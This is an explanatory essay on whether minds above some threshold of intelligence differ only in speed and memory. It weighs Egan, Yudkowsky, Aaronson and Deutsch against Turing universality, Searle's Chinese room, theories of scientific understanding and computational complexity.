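# Is there a level of intelligence above which minds differ only in speed and scale?

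## The claim and what would count as an answer

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Writers on science and artificial intelligence disagree about how such a mind would differ from a human one. Some hold that all minds above some level of intelligence can understand the same things and differ only in speed, memory and knowledge. This report calls that view the threshold claim. Others hold that there are ideas a less intelligent mind could never understand, however long it worked on them.

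The Australian science-fiction writer Greg Egan put the first view in an interview with Russell Blackford for the magazine *Aurealis* (2009). He said humans have crossed a threshold that puts them "in a certain sense" on an equal footing with any other being that can reason abstractly. He compared this to computers. Once a machine can perform a few basic operations, a programmer can make it do any calculation that any other computer can do, given enough memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. Egan's 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac did, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspected that something similar holds for minds. Aliens with a billion years of history would know a great deal that people do not, but people could understand it with "enough patience, and a very large notebook".

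Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had already taken the opposite view in *Complex Novelty* (2008), a blog post on whether a very long-lived mind would run out of things worth learning. One of his examples was the Rubik's Cube. A person who struggles with the cube for the first time can learn general ideas from it, such as parity. Parity here means that legal moves preserve certain odd-or-even properties, so some arrangements can never come up. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone to grasp parity. He wrote that some insights cannot be understood at all without a brain "of sufficient size and sufficient design", that humans are not at the top of that scale, and that he did not think it should have a top. He named Egan as someone who seemed to believe the reverse, and Egan confirmed this in his interview,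 which appeared eight months later. Yudkowsky called the topic deep but did not pursue it, and both men gave their positions in only a few hedged sentences.

*Complex Novelty* also describes a much milder obstacle. Some insights depend on earlier ones, so a person who has solved the cube will find it easier to invent group theory, the branch of algebra that describes such puzzles. Study closes this kind of gap. A quantitative difference between two minds is one in how fast, how much or how reliably they understand, and more time or storage would remove it. A qualitative difference is one in what they can understand at all, and no added time or external storage would remove it. We can't tell which kind of difference separates two minds just from seeing that one has an idea and the other lacks it.

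Egan allows people patience and a notebook, so his claim is about what they can do in principle, with unlimited time, patience and external storage. It doesn't cover what they can do in practice, within a human life or the life of a civilisation. Somebody could accept everything Egan said and still expect a faster mind to leave humanity hopelessly behind.

### Four claims in one

The threshold claim bundles together several propositions, and a person can hold some of them without the rest.

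The claim first requires a threshold, a level above which extra intelligence stops widening the range of things a mind can understand. Yudkowsky denies outright that one exists. When Blackford quoted Egan's passage in his blog post *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), a reader signing as wsinda objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same reasoning they should be able to understand people. That would be a good reply to someone who relied on shared hardware alone, but Egan put the threshold at abstract reasoning, which earthworms lack. He still needs to explain what abstract reasoning adds, and why nothing further up the scale could add as much again.

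Humans also have to be above the threshold, and it matters which humans. Another of Blackford's readers joked that Einstein managed to explain his ideas to "those of us who aren't too stupid", which, taken seriously, implies that some people are above the threshold and others below it. If some adults could not learn general relativity from any amount of teaching, either they fall below the threshold or they lack something quantitative, such as the attention span to sit through the lessons. The threshold could also lie above everyone now alive.

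A further claim is that minds above the threshold can understand all of physical reality. This doesn't follow from their being equal, because they might all understand exactly the same things and be unable to understand the rest. They would then share what philosophers call cognitive closure, in which a mind's makeup prevents it from ever grasping a certain concept or theory. Egan's aliens, for example, can tell people only what the aliens themselves have understood.

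Finally, the remaining differences must be only in speed, memory and knowledge. Athena Andreadis, replying to Blackford's post, thought that minds might be equally able to understand things yet think differently, and reach different conclusions, because of their bodies and surroundings. Understanding an idea is also different from coming up with it. Egan's aliens do the explaining, whereas the physicist David Deutsch's "universal explainer" can both create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. The most serious doubt concerns working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine ideas at one moment. Harald Striepe, another reader, argued that conscious understanding depends on it because a person has to model many things at once. A notebook can store those things, but it doesn't combine them in anyone's head. If Striepe is right, a larger working memory looks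 like a purely quantitative advantage but could turn out to be a qualitative one.

### What it takes to understand something

If you add up the odd numbers starting from 1, the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, all perfect squares. A student can prove this with a little algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)², so the pattern continues forever. The student may be able to check every step and still not understand why the totals are squares.

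The total can be drawn as a square of dots, *n* on a side. Adding a row and a column takes *n* dots along one edge, *n* along another and one in the corner, which is the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can work out a case they were never taught. Cubes also grow in layers. Starting from a single block, the layers add 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must equal 4³.

Mathematicians have long insisted that understanding a proof takes more than checking its steps. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2024) quotes Bourbaki, the collective pseudonym of a group of French mathematicians, who held that nobody has really understood a proof by only "verifying step by step the correctness of the deductions". One must also see the ideas that led to this chain of steps rather than another. The paper also quotes Henri Poincaré on people who do not think they have understood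 a proof while its steps seem to them "engendered by caprice".

Whether Egan is right depends heavily on which standard we use. If checking each line were enough, the threshold claim would be close to trivial, at least for proofs, because anyone who can compare symbols and never tires can check a proof of any length. A clerk with pencil and paper could even carry out the program of a vastly better mind step by step, and get the right answers without understanding any of them. By Bourbaki's standard, the claim could easily be false.

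Correct predictions don't amount to understanding either. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it, but they would also want to know how it made its predictions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was the closest thing to such an oracle at the time. Krenn and colleagues expected it to change biochemistry but said it did not directly provide understanding.

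They turned to the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks for a positive definition. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest version of the account. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations". For example, chemists cannot solve the quantum-mechanical equations exactly for any but the tiniest molecules, so they picture the regions where electrons are likely to be, and judge from how those regions overlap whether two molecules will react.

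On this account, intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory. This favours Egan's view, since people can acquire skills and invent new pictures, and a theory that nobody can work with today may become workable. The condition about exact calculations is less favourable, because a person who has to consult the notebook for every consequence does not meet it, however much the notebook contains. De Regt and colleagues treat the condition as sufficient but not necessary, and they expect other disciplines to need other tests, so failing to meet it does not prove a lack of understanding. But it does show a weak point in Egan's view, which is the step from having something written down to having it in mind.

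The account may also be too generous. A just-so story, a tidy explanation made up to fit the facts, seems able to satisfy it, as a reviewer pointed out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews when discussing *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the 2017 book in which de Regt developed the account. This matters when comparing minds, because people could easily come away from the aliens' lecture with a tidy story and a feeling of insight. A safer standard is what the learner can then do. In the sense relevant to this dispute, understanding something means grasping why it is the case well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and foresee its consequences.

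Even that leaves borderline cases, because understanding comes in degrees, as *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) emphasises. Suppose a physicist works for years on the aliens' theory and ends up with a rough but usable understanding of it. Egan could count that as a success, while Yudkowsky could reply that the understanding stayed rough. A qualitative difference could exist without total incomprehension, if there is a depth of understanding beyond which further study adds nothing.

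### Who does the understanding

Egan said that "we" could come to grips with the aliens' knowledge. "We" could mean one person working unaided, one person with a notebook and a computer, or a civilisation working over centuries.

The claim is hardly worth defending for a person without aids, because human lives are short and human brains are small, and Egan himself included a notebook. Yudkowsky wrote about the size and design of a brain. Both could be right if a person with a notebook can reach some insights that no human brain can reach alone. Yudkowsky's claim contradicts Egan's only if it also holds for a brain with a notebook.

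Computers complicate matters because a sufficiently capable one might do the understanding itself. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that an AI system that understands something but cannot pass that understanding on to people adds nothing to human understanding, however capable it is. They also note that people can gain knowledge through testimony, whereas understanding requires them to grasp the subject themselves. A person who merely accepts the machine's answer therefore learns a fact without necessarily understanding it.

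Civilisations have the best chance. Heidari and Mohseni hold that a group can understand something no single member fully grasps, because its members depend on one another and each holds a part. They share the philosopher Boyd's concern that group understanding becomes empty if no member needs to grasp anything. So they require that the grasp be spread across human members, that the community be able to check and contest the result, and that it pass the ability on to newcomers. A theory could meet those conditions even if its parts were spread across a thousand people and nobody saw why the whole theory worked. It is unclear whether that is enough for Egan, since it resembles the case of the student who gets every line of the algebra right but misses the idea.

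### What could settle it

No human can meet the obvious challenge to Yudkowsky, which is to give an example of a thought that humans cannot have. To state an idea well enough for others to recognize it as a real idea and not noise, a person would have to grasp it. People would lack examples whether or not such ideas exist, so the lack is not evidence for Egan. The chimpanzee is a usable example only because people understand parity and can watch the chimpanzee fail to understand it. In the human case, a mind above the human level would have to observe the failure, and people would have to take its word for it.

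Sometimes, though, we can detect an idea by its effects without having it ourselves. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines "Alien Concepts" as concepts that play a causal part in a neural network's computation but that humans fundamentally cannot comprehend. The strong form of its opposing hypothesis, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that humans could understand all of a network's behaviour given enough time, good concise explanations, and cognitive tools such as memory devices. A weaker form covers only most of the behaviour, which might be measured by the share of variance that the explanations account for. This is nearly the same dispute as the one between Egan and Yudkowsky, except that it concerns neural networks, which researchers can open up and examine, instead of aliens.

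Krenn and colleagues propose another test, in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a human referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee cannot tell their explanations apart in quality across various contexts, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. They add that a machine that truly understands something will be able to pass that understanding on to someone else, and that this "should always be possible", even for ideas far beyond what experts now know. This assumes most of the threshold claim. If Yudkowsky is right, a machine could understand something perfectly well and still fail the test because of the student's limits.

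Egan's view would gain support if machines repeatedly reached ideas that the best human experts could not follow at first, but that people later learned to explain, extend and foresee the consequences of. The time and paper people needed could keep growing, as long as they never reached a point where more of both stopped helping. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if learners with good teachers, good tools and many years stopped improving well short of the machine's performance on new cases, even though the same machine taught them other difficult things without trouble. Neither result would be final. Learners who have been stuck for ten years may only need a better explanation. A run of successes may only mean that the machines have not yet gone far beyond human level, or that people gave up on the harder ideas and nobody counted those failures.

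## The argument from universal computation

Egan's comparison between his old Amiga and his new iMac rests on a well-established result in computer science. The British mathematician Alan Turing published it in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. He wanted to know which calculations a person could do just by following rules, without insight or luck, so he needed to describe exactly what such a person does.

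### From a clerk to a universal machine

Turing pictured a clerk doing sums on squared paper. The clerk looks at one square at a time and has a finite number of symbols to tell apart and a finite number of states of mind, such as "carrying a one". What the clerk does next depends only on the current symbol and state. Turing reduced this to a strip of paper, the tape, which is as long as the job requires, and a head that sits over one square of it. For every combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Computer scientists call this a Turing machine.

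A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number needs only three rules. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and stops. If it reads a blank square, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s, turns the 0 before them into a 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The same three rules work on a number with a million digits.

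Other tables multiply, sort names or play chess, but each such machine does one job. Turing saw that a table of rules is itself a finite list of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. He designed a machine whose rules never change. Its tape holds another machine's table, a copy of that machine's tape, and a note of that machine's state and position. The head finds the symbol at the noted position, searches the table for the line that fits the symbol and the state, writes what the line gives, and updates the note. This reproduces one step of the other machine, and by repeating the cycle, Turing's machine does everything the other would do, only more slowly. It can add or play chess, depending on which table is on its tape. Such a machine is called universal, and an ordinary computer that loads programs into its memory works on the same principle.

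A finite automaton is weaker than a Turing machine. It reads its input once, from left to right, and has no tape to write on, so it can keep track of things only by changing state. Suppose an automaton with a hundred states has to check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. There are 101 possible counts from zero to a hundred, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. It then gives the same answer when either row is followed by the same closing brackets, even if they match only one of the rows. More time doesn't help. A Turing machine with a handful of states can check a row of any length because it has a tape and rules for using it, which let it cross off one opening and one closing bracket at a time.

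Nobody has found a kind of machine as far above Turing's as his is above the automaton. Other mathematicians in the 1930s defined step-by-step calculation in different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. Extra tapes, extra processors and quantum computers can speed up some calculations, but a universal machine could eventually do all of them. An ordinary computer changes a finite amount of data by fixed rules at each step, and a universal machine can copy those steps one by one.

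Mathematicians can still define a device stronger than a Turing machine, one that always answers correctly whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no machine of his kind can do this, and nobody knows of a physical process that could. The ceiling on computation is therefore partly a theorem and partly a belief about physics. David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes this dependence on physics part of his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In a 2012 review, Howard Barnum praises the book's illustration of how physical law affects computational "and perhaps reasoning power".

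### How little it takes

A system much simpler than a computer chip can be universal. One example is Rule 110, in which a row of cells, each black or white, changes in steps. The only rule is that a cell is black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless it and both its neighbours are black, in which case it turns white. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows into 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

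On longer rows, small patterns drift across a regular background and change when they collide. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suspected in the 1980s that Rule 110 was universal, and Matthew Cook, who had worked for him, published a proof in 2004. Cook used the drifting patterns as symbols and arranged their collisions to carry out a simple system for rewriting strings of symbols. That system can compute anything a Turing machine can.

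A row of cells with a rule that fits in one sentence can, in principle, do whatever an iMac can. But someone has to choose a starting row that encodes the program, and that row is enormous even for a small calculation. Almost any row picked at random will compute nothing of interest. A system that can run a program may still lack that program, and this matters a great deal when the argument turns to minds.

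### Three arguments from computers to minds

Egan argues by analogy:

1. Any computer that can perform a few basic operations is universal, given enough time and memory.
2. Minds that reason abstractly are similar, in that they all rely on the same basic set of general-purpose tools.
3. So any mind that reasons abstractly can understand whatever any other mind can, given enough patience and a large notebook.

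The premise about computers is all but proven, but Egan offered the one about minds only as a suspicion. Engineers can list a computer's basic operations and prove that the list is sufficient, while nobody has such a list for abstract reasoning. Egan is guessing that the list would be short and that humans would already have everything on it.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar conclusion in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Most of the post explains why he doubted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson agreed that machines might one day far surpass people. What he had trouble with was the notion that such machines would be no more comprehensible to people than people are to dogs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

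1. Above a certain threshold, every computing machine can simulate every other one, though some are slower.
2. People are above that threshold, and superintelligent machines would be computing machines too.
3. So people could simulate a superintelligent machine, and its advantage over them would be one of speed.
4. So people could understand a history made by such machines, but only "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

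Aaronson states the first premise and the conclusion, and he needs the two middle steps to connect them. His example is a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than normal, and so does in an hour the thinking that would take anyone else about fourteen months. This example makes the conclusion too easy, because the fast thinker is already human. A machine of a different design might be hard to follow for reasons other than speed. For example, a beginner can replay a grandmaster's chess game at one move a day without understanding why the grandmaster gave up a rook.

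The post does show that the existence of lower levels of intelligence doesn't prove that there are higher ones. People often look at snails, fish, mice, dogs and humans and assume that there must be more levels above humans. Aaronson answers that someone who looked at finite automata and Turing machines could make the same assumption about computation, and would be wrong. This doesn't establish that intelligence has a top level as computation does, still less that humans have reached it.

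Deutsch's argument is the most developed of the three. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he was asked why artificial minds would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and he split his answer into hardware and software. The hardware half goes like this:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
2. People can add speed and memory, using the same technology that makes any other thinker faster.
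3. If some kinds of thought depend on a specialised part of the brain, an artificial device could compute which signals that part would send and which chemicals it would adjust, and do the same job.
4. So no difference in hardware can put an idea permanently out of people's reach.

Deutsch accepts limits that come from speed and size, and denies only that there are limits of another kind. He accepts, for example, that two people will have only so many conversations before they die, and that some instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

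The software half comes mainly from his book:

1. Knowledge of the world consists of explanations, and people create these by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
2. This process can reach any explanation that can be understood at all, which makes people universal explainers.
3. So no other mind, natural or artificial, can understand something that people could not also come to understand.

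The argument depends on its second step, which Deutsch supports with a dilemma. If something is beyond people because they lack speed or memory, computers can supply them. If no such help would be enough, he thinks that calling it beyond people amounts to saying that the world can't be explained. But the dilemma leaves out the possibility in dispute, which is that the world can be explained to some minds and not to others.

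He also points to other systems that became universal through a small change. A tally needs a new stroke for every unit, while ten digits and place value are enough to write every whole number. But the digits are not universal for all numbers, because you can't write out the square root of 2 exactly however many you use. A claim that something is universal therefore has to say what it is universal for. Turing defined calculation and then proved that one machine could do every calculation. No one has defined explanation that exactly, so no one can prove that guessing and criticising will reach every explanation.

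Deutsch takes his account of guessing and criticising from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, even the best theories are probably false, and science advances by replacing them with theories closer to the truth. Barnum, who admires much of the book, says that how this works "is far from settled". If it is unclear how guessing and criticising brings theories closer to the truth, it is hard to be confident that it can reach every truth. Barnum also suspects that Deutsch overrates explanation compared with other uses of reason.

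### The trained chimpanzee

All three arguments need a step from "can run any program" to "can understand anything". Suppose a trainer teaches a chimpanzee to act as the head of a universal Turing machine. The chimpanzee looks at a symbol, finds the matching line in a table, copies the mark given there and moves one square along. Real chimpanzees get bored and make mistakes, but Egan allows people unlimited patience and paper, so we should allow the chimpanzee the same. The tape encodes a complete simulation of a mathematician's brain. After an extremely long time, the marks on the tape correspond to the mathematician discovering a theorem and seeing why it is true.

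The chimpanzee has moved along a lot of paper without learning any mathematics, and a suitably trained dog could do the same. If being able to run any program were enough to be able to understand anything, the chimpanzee would be the mathematician's equal. It isn't, so being able to run any program can't be enough. A person who spent aeons working through a superintelligence's program might likewise not understand what the superintelligence understands.

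The example resembles a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the book and passes out other shapes. These are excellent answers, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding, whether a man or a machine runs it.

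The chimpanzee objection assumes much less than that. Someone who believes that computers can understand things can still accept that whoever carries out the steps of a computation doesn't thereby understand what they add up to. The best-known answer to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. This answer strengthens the chimpanzee objection, because if it is right, the chimpanzee and its tape together understand mathematics, though the chimpanzee alone doesn't. Likewise, a person simulating a superintelligence with pencil and paper would create another mind without learning what it knows.

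Searle tried to block that answer by having the man memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The man still wouldn't understand Chinese, and he couldn't use the answers to order dinner or tell a friend what the questions were about. Searle's critics can reply that the man's head now contains two minds. That would defend the claim that the program understands, but it doesn't help Egan, who wanted people to understand the aliens themselves, not just run an alien mind in their heads.

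Aaronson can't avoid the problem by agreeing with Searle, whose view he calls a philosophical dead end in the same post. He presumably thinks a simulated mind would understand things, in which case the simulation would understand them, not the person with the pencil.

Deutsch's better reply is that understanding lies in the program, and that a creature can acquire programs it doesn't have yet. The chimpanzee at the tape is running an ape's program that moves marks about, not the mathematician's program as its own mind. When Patel asked about people who can't do tasks that others find easy, Deutsch said that even an ape could be given a fully human intellect, though transferring the program would take intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has much less memory than a human, but he guessed that it would have enough, since people never use all of theirs at once. He added that the project would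 be highly immoral because it would create a person in deficient hardware.

This answers the objection as far as hardware goes. But if Deutsch is right about the ape, its brain can run the same programs as a human brain, and yet no amount of study would let it understand algebra. Someone would first have to rewrite its neurons, which would produce what Deutsch calls a person, and that is different from teaching an ape algebra. So two creatures can both have universal hardware and still differ qualitatively in what they can learn. The same could be true of a human and a superintelligence.

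To rule that out, Deutsch has to show that people can acquire any program by learning, without surgery. His example in the interview is his fellow writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to go through the process. Nothing in Hall's brain prevents him. Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. These are good examples of acquiring a program, but people invented Mandarin, and every healthy child in a Mandarin-speaking home learns it. People might not be able to learn an idea from a mind of another design. Deutsch says that wanting to learn is not always enough and that a person's existing software must be "conceptually ready". If it isn't, other learning may prepare it, as arithmetic prepares a child for algebra. But the dispute is about whether such a path always exists.

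Egan could also say that people can do more than the chimpanzee does. A person working through a strange program can look for patterns, name a sequence that keeps coming up, guess what it is for, or change a line and see what happens. Programmers often come to understand other people's code this way. The strongest support universality gives Egan is that a person with a copy of a superintelligence's program and enough time could inspect every step. But Turing's theorem doesn't guarantee that she will find the patterns, or that any are small enough for her to grasp.

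### Finite brains

A true universal machine has an unlimited tape, and no brain has unlimited memory. Strictly speaking, a brain on its own is an enormous finite automaton. Like the automaton with the brackets, it must fail on some tasks simply because they are too long, and so must the iMac. Computer scientists call real computers universal anyway, because they are limited by their memory rather than their design, and anyone can buy more memory.

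Writing extends human memory. Turing's clerk had a limited number of states of mind and did everything else on paper, so limited internal memory doesn't prevent calculation as long as the clerk can read and write reliably. This answers the finite-memory objection for calculation, at least in principle, but not for understanding. Paper adds storage without increasing the number of states of mind. That fixed number doesn't affect which answers the clerk can reach, but if Striepe is right about working memory, it might determine whether anyone understands why those answers are correct.

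Deutsch can go further here than Egan because he allows people to extend their brains. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use that technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily, but Deutsch may well be right that it is possible in principle. However, wiring a large artificial extension into someone's brain changes the claim, because Egan assumed only patience and a notebook. Yudkowsky could accept the result, since he would say that the person now has a brain of sufficient size and design.

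To run a new program, a universal computer also needs a way to load it. The owner of a computer can wipe it and load something else, but nobody can do that to a brain. Many washing machines contain a small processor that is universal apart from its limited memory. It could play chess if someone replaced its program, but pressing the buttons on the front would never make it do so, because they only choose between washes. People take in new programs through their senses, using whatever is already in their heads, and some of that may be fixed. The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that humans are born with the basic structure of language, and Immanuel Kant held that the mind imposes certain categories, such as cause, on everything it experiences. If some of this equipment can't be changed, there may be ideas that people can never take in.

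Deutsch agrees that some software is genetic, but he told Patel that this means only that "it's there at the beginning", not that it can't be changed. The history of physics gives him some support. People seem to be born expecting objects to be in one place at a time, yet physicists have learned to work with quantum mechanics, in which that expectation fails. So people can set aside at least some of their built-in assumptions, which is evidence against comparing the mind to a washing machine. It isn't evidence that they can set aside all of them, and if there is one we can never set aside, we might not be able to tell that we have it.

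### What universality leaves to explain

If a row of black and white cells can be universal, universality is a poor candidate for what sets humans apart. A chimpanzee's brain almost certainly contains the parts needed to build a universal computer, and a large enough collection of earthworm neurons might too. The threshold for universality then lies far below the human level, and chimpanzees crossed it without developing physics. Something else must account for the difference between chimpanzees and people, and we can't assume that it, too, is either present or absent, with no degrees in between.

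Egan can reply that he was talking about whole creatures, not their parts. A person can read a list of unfamiliar rules and follow them on purpose, whatever they are about. A chimpanzee can't read the list, even if its neurons could in theory be wired to do so. This difference is real and may be an important threshold in the history of life. But the ability is that of Turing's clerk, who can follow any rules without needing to understand them.

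Deutsch accepts the point. He never thought that hardware distinguished people from apes, and he attributes the whole difference to the program. On his account, animals inherit extraordinarily sophisticated programs. A wolf running through a forest avoids trees in an arrangement no wolf has met before, but this isn't creative, because another wolf with the same genes would do the same thing in the same place. People telling a story about a wolf around a campfire need less sophisticated programming, yet no wolf can do what they are doing. Deutsch puts storytelling in the same category as explanation.

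Patel gave Deutsch the example of a cat that opens a door by jumping on the handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. That looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch thought the cat's program for jumping on branches could account for it. Patel's more general point was that if a limited form of creativity can exist, humans may have a limited form too, though one much wider than the cat's. Even if Deutsch is right about the cat, he needs a reason why creativity can't come in degrees, and the theory of computation doesn't provide one. He can no longer appeal to Turing's proof that there is nothing above the threshold, because he has moved the threshold from the hardware to the program.

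### Deutsch on artificial explainers

Deutsch's view implies that a machine could become a universal explainer, since only the program matters. He doesn't think large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become one merely by training on ever more text. In July 2026 he was the speaker at a discussion on "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm", part of the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme, and the title suggests he had not changed his mind.

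Deutsch discussed machine intelligence with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by live link to an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025. TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, which draws on a report in Business Insider, describes the exchange. Deutsch said that real intelligence creates knowledge and doesn't just remix it. Altman asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could also explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind.

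The theory alone would not have been enough for Deutsch, who also wants to hear how the system arrived at it. He says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and not about translating them into actions (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). Scientists have to see a problem before they can guess at an answer, but a system that produced the right equations on request might have found them without having any problem of its own.

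This test of whether a machine is an explainer assumes that people can follow its explanation. If GPT-8 passed, physicists would have a theory of quantum gravity they could understand, and Egan would have another example to support his view. A machine whose theory no physicist could ever follow could also tell its story, but Deutsch couldn't know whether the story was a good one.

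## How much speed and memory alone can change

Egan, Aaronson and Deutsch treat greater speed and memory as lesser advantages, because a person with enough time and paper could make up for lacking them. But that can take longer than the universe has existed.

The largest supercomputers do roughly 10¹⁸ steps a second, or a billion billion. A person retracing one second of that work with pencil and paper, at one step a second and without sleeping, would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Her own neurons do an enormous amount of work every second, but she can't use them to run somebody else's program directly, so she has to do it by hand.

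The fast mind in Aaronson's 2008 post was only ten thousand times faster than a human one. Aaronson (2011) gave differences in speed more weight. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, he wrote that some quantitative gaps are so vast that "one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well", and compared reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Unlimited time would still close such a gap, so Egan's claim still holds in principle, but it gives people no practical help with a machine that has so large an advantage.

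Paper is less of a problem than time because space, unlike time, can be reused, as Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that a machine can reproduce any computation of *t* steps using memory proportional to at most √(*t* log *t*). For 10¹⁸ steps, that is roughly 8 billion squares of paper instead of a billion billion, ignoring constant factors. The method saves paper by recomputing intermediate results whenever it needs them, so it takes even longer.

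Still, Egan's argument requires a big enough notebook as well as patience. A machine with *B* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴮ different states, so if it runs for more than 2ᴮ steps, it must repeat a state and loop forever, after which more time doesn't help.

### The cost of a different design

A person who follows a machine of another design must look up each step in a table, as Turing's universal machine does, and keep track of where she is. In 1966, the computer scientists Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns found a way to keep this extra work small. Their universal machine reproduces *t* steps of any other Turing machine in about *t* × log *t* steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine it is copying. For 10¹⁸ steps, the logarithm is about 60, and a sixtyfold delay is tiny compared with the factor of 10¹⁸ that separates the two speeds.

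This supports part of Egan's view, because it means a difference in design adds little to the computation needed to follow another mind's steps. Quantum computers may be an exception. Every known way of simulating them in general on ordinary computers takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, though nobody has proved that this growth is unavoidable.

Cheap simulation also helps to prove that extra time is worth having. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers with more time can solve strictly more problems. Let *n* be the length of the input. Some problems can be solved in *n*³ steps but not in *n*², however clever the programmer. The proof, which Aaronson describes as a scaled-down version of Turing's argument about programs that never stop, goes roughly like this:

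1. Take the following task. Given the text of a program, *n* symbols long, find out whether the program answers yes or no within about *n*² steps when it receives its own text as input. Then give the opposite answer.
2. A computer with *n*³ steps can do this for any long enough text by simulating the program, because simulation costs little extra.
3. Suppose some program could do the same task in *n*² steps. Give it its own text, padded with blanks if it is too short.
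4. It now has to give the opposite of the answer it gives, which is impossible. So no such program exists.

The theorem concerns time limits that grow with the size of the problem. Making a machine a million times faster doesn't turn an *n*² limit into an *n*³ limit, because *n*³ eventually exceeds *n*² by more than any fixed factor. The theorem doesn't refute Egan either, since a slow mind with unlimited time can always take the *n*³ steps. But it does show that cleverness can't always make up for a lack of time. For some problems a much faster method doesn't exist, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one.

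### When problems grow

Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. An exponential count of 2ⁿ doubles whenever the problem gets one unit larger. The table compares a person using an efficient method at one step a second with a machine using an inefficient method at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

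| Problem size *n* | *n*² steps | Time for the person | 2ⁿ steps | Time for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | under 2 minutes | 1,024 | a millionth of a billionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | 15 minutes | about 10⁹ | a billionth of a second |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1 hour | about 10¹⁸ | just over a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | under 3 hours | about 10³⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 300 | 90,000 | 25 hours | about 10⁹⁰ | about 10⁶⁵ years |

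For a problem of size 100, a person using an efficient method finishes in an afternoon, while a far faster machine using an inefficient method needs 40,000 years. If both used the inefficient method, the machine could solve problems only about 60 units larger than the person could in the same time.

Aaronson gives an example of how much a better method can help. A standard logic-solving program asked to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with no more than one pigeon in each, tries one arrangement after another and would still be running when the stars had burned out. A child who can count sees at once that it can't be done. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to establish this.

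A single idea can help more than any realistic increase in speed. This could support either side of the dispute. A superintelligence with an idea that people lacked might have a lead they couldn't close with any computer they could build. But if it could explain the idea to them, as an adult can explain counting to a child, most of that lead would disappear.

### Finding an answer and checking it

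It is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. Filling in a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Šekrst and Skansi give the example of a conference organiser who has 400 applicants, room for 100 of them, and a list of pairs who can't stand each other. If someone hands her a list of 100 guests, she can quickly check that it contains no such pair. To find one by trying every combination, she would have to go through about 10⁹⁶ of them. (Šekrst and Skansi give 3 × 10²⁷, which is far too low.)

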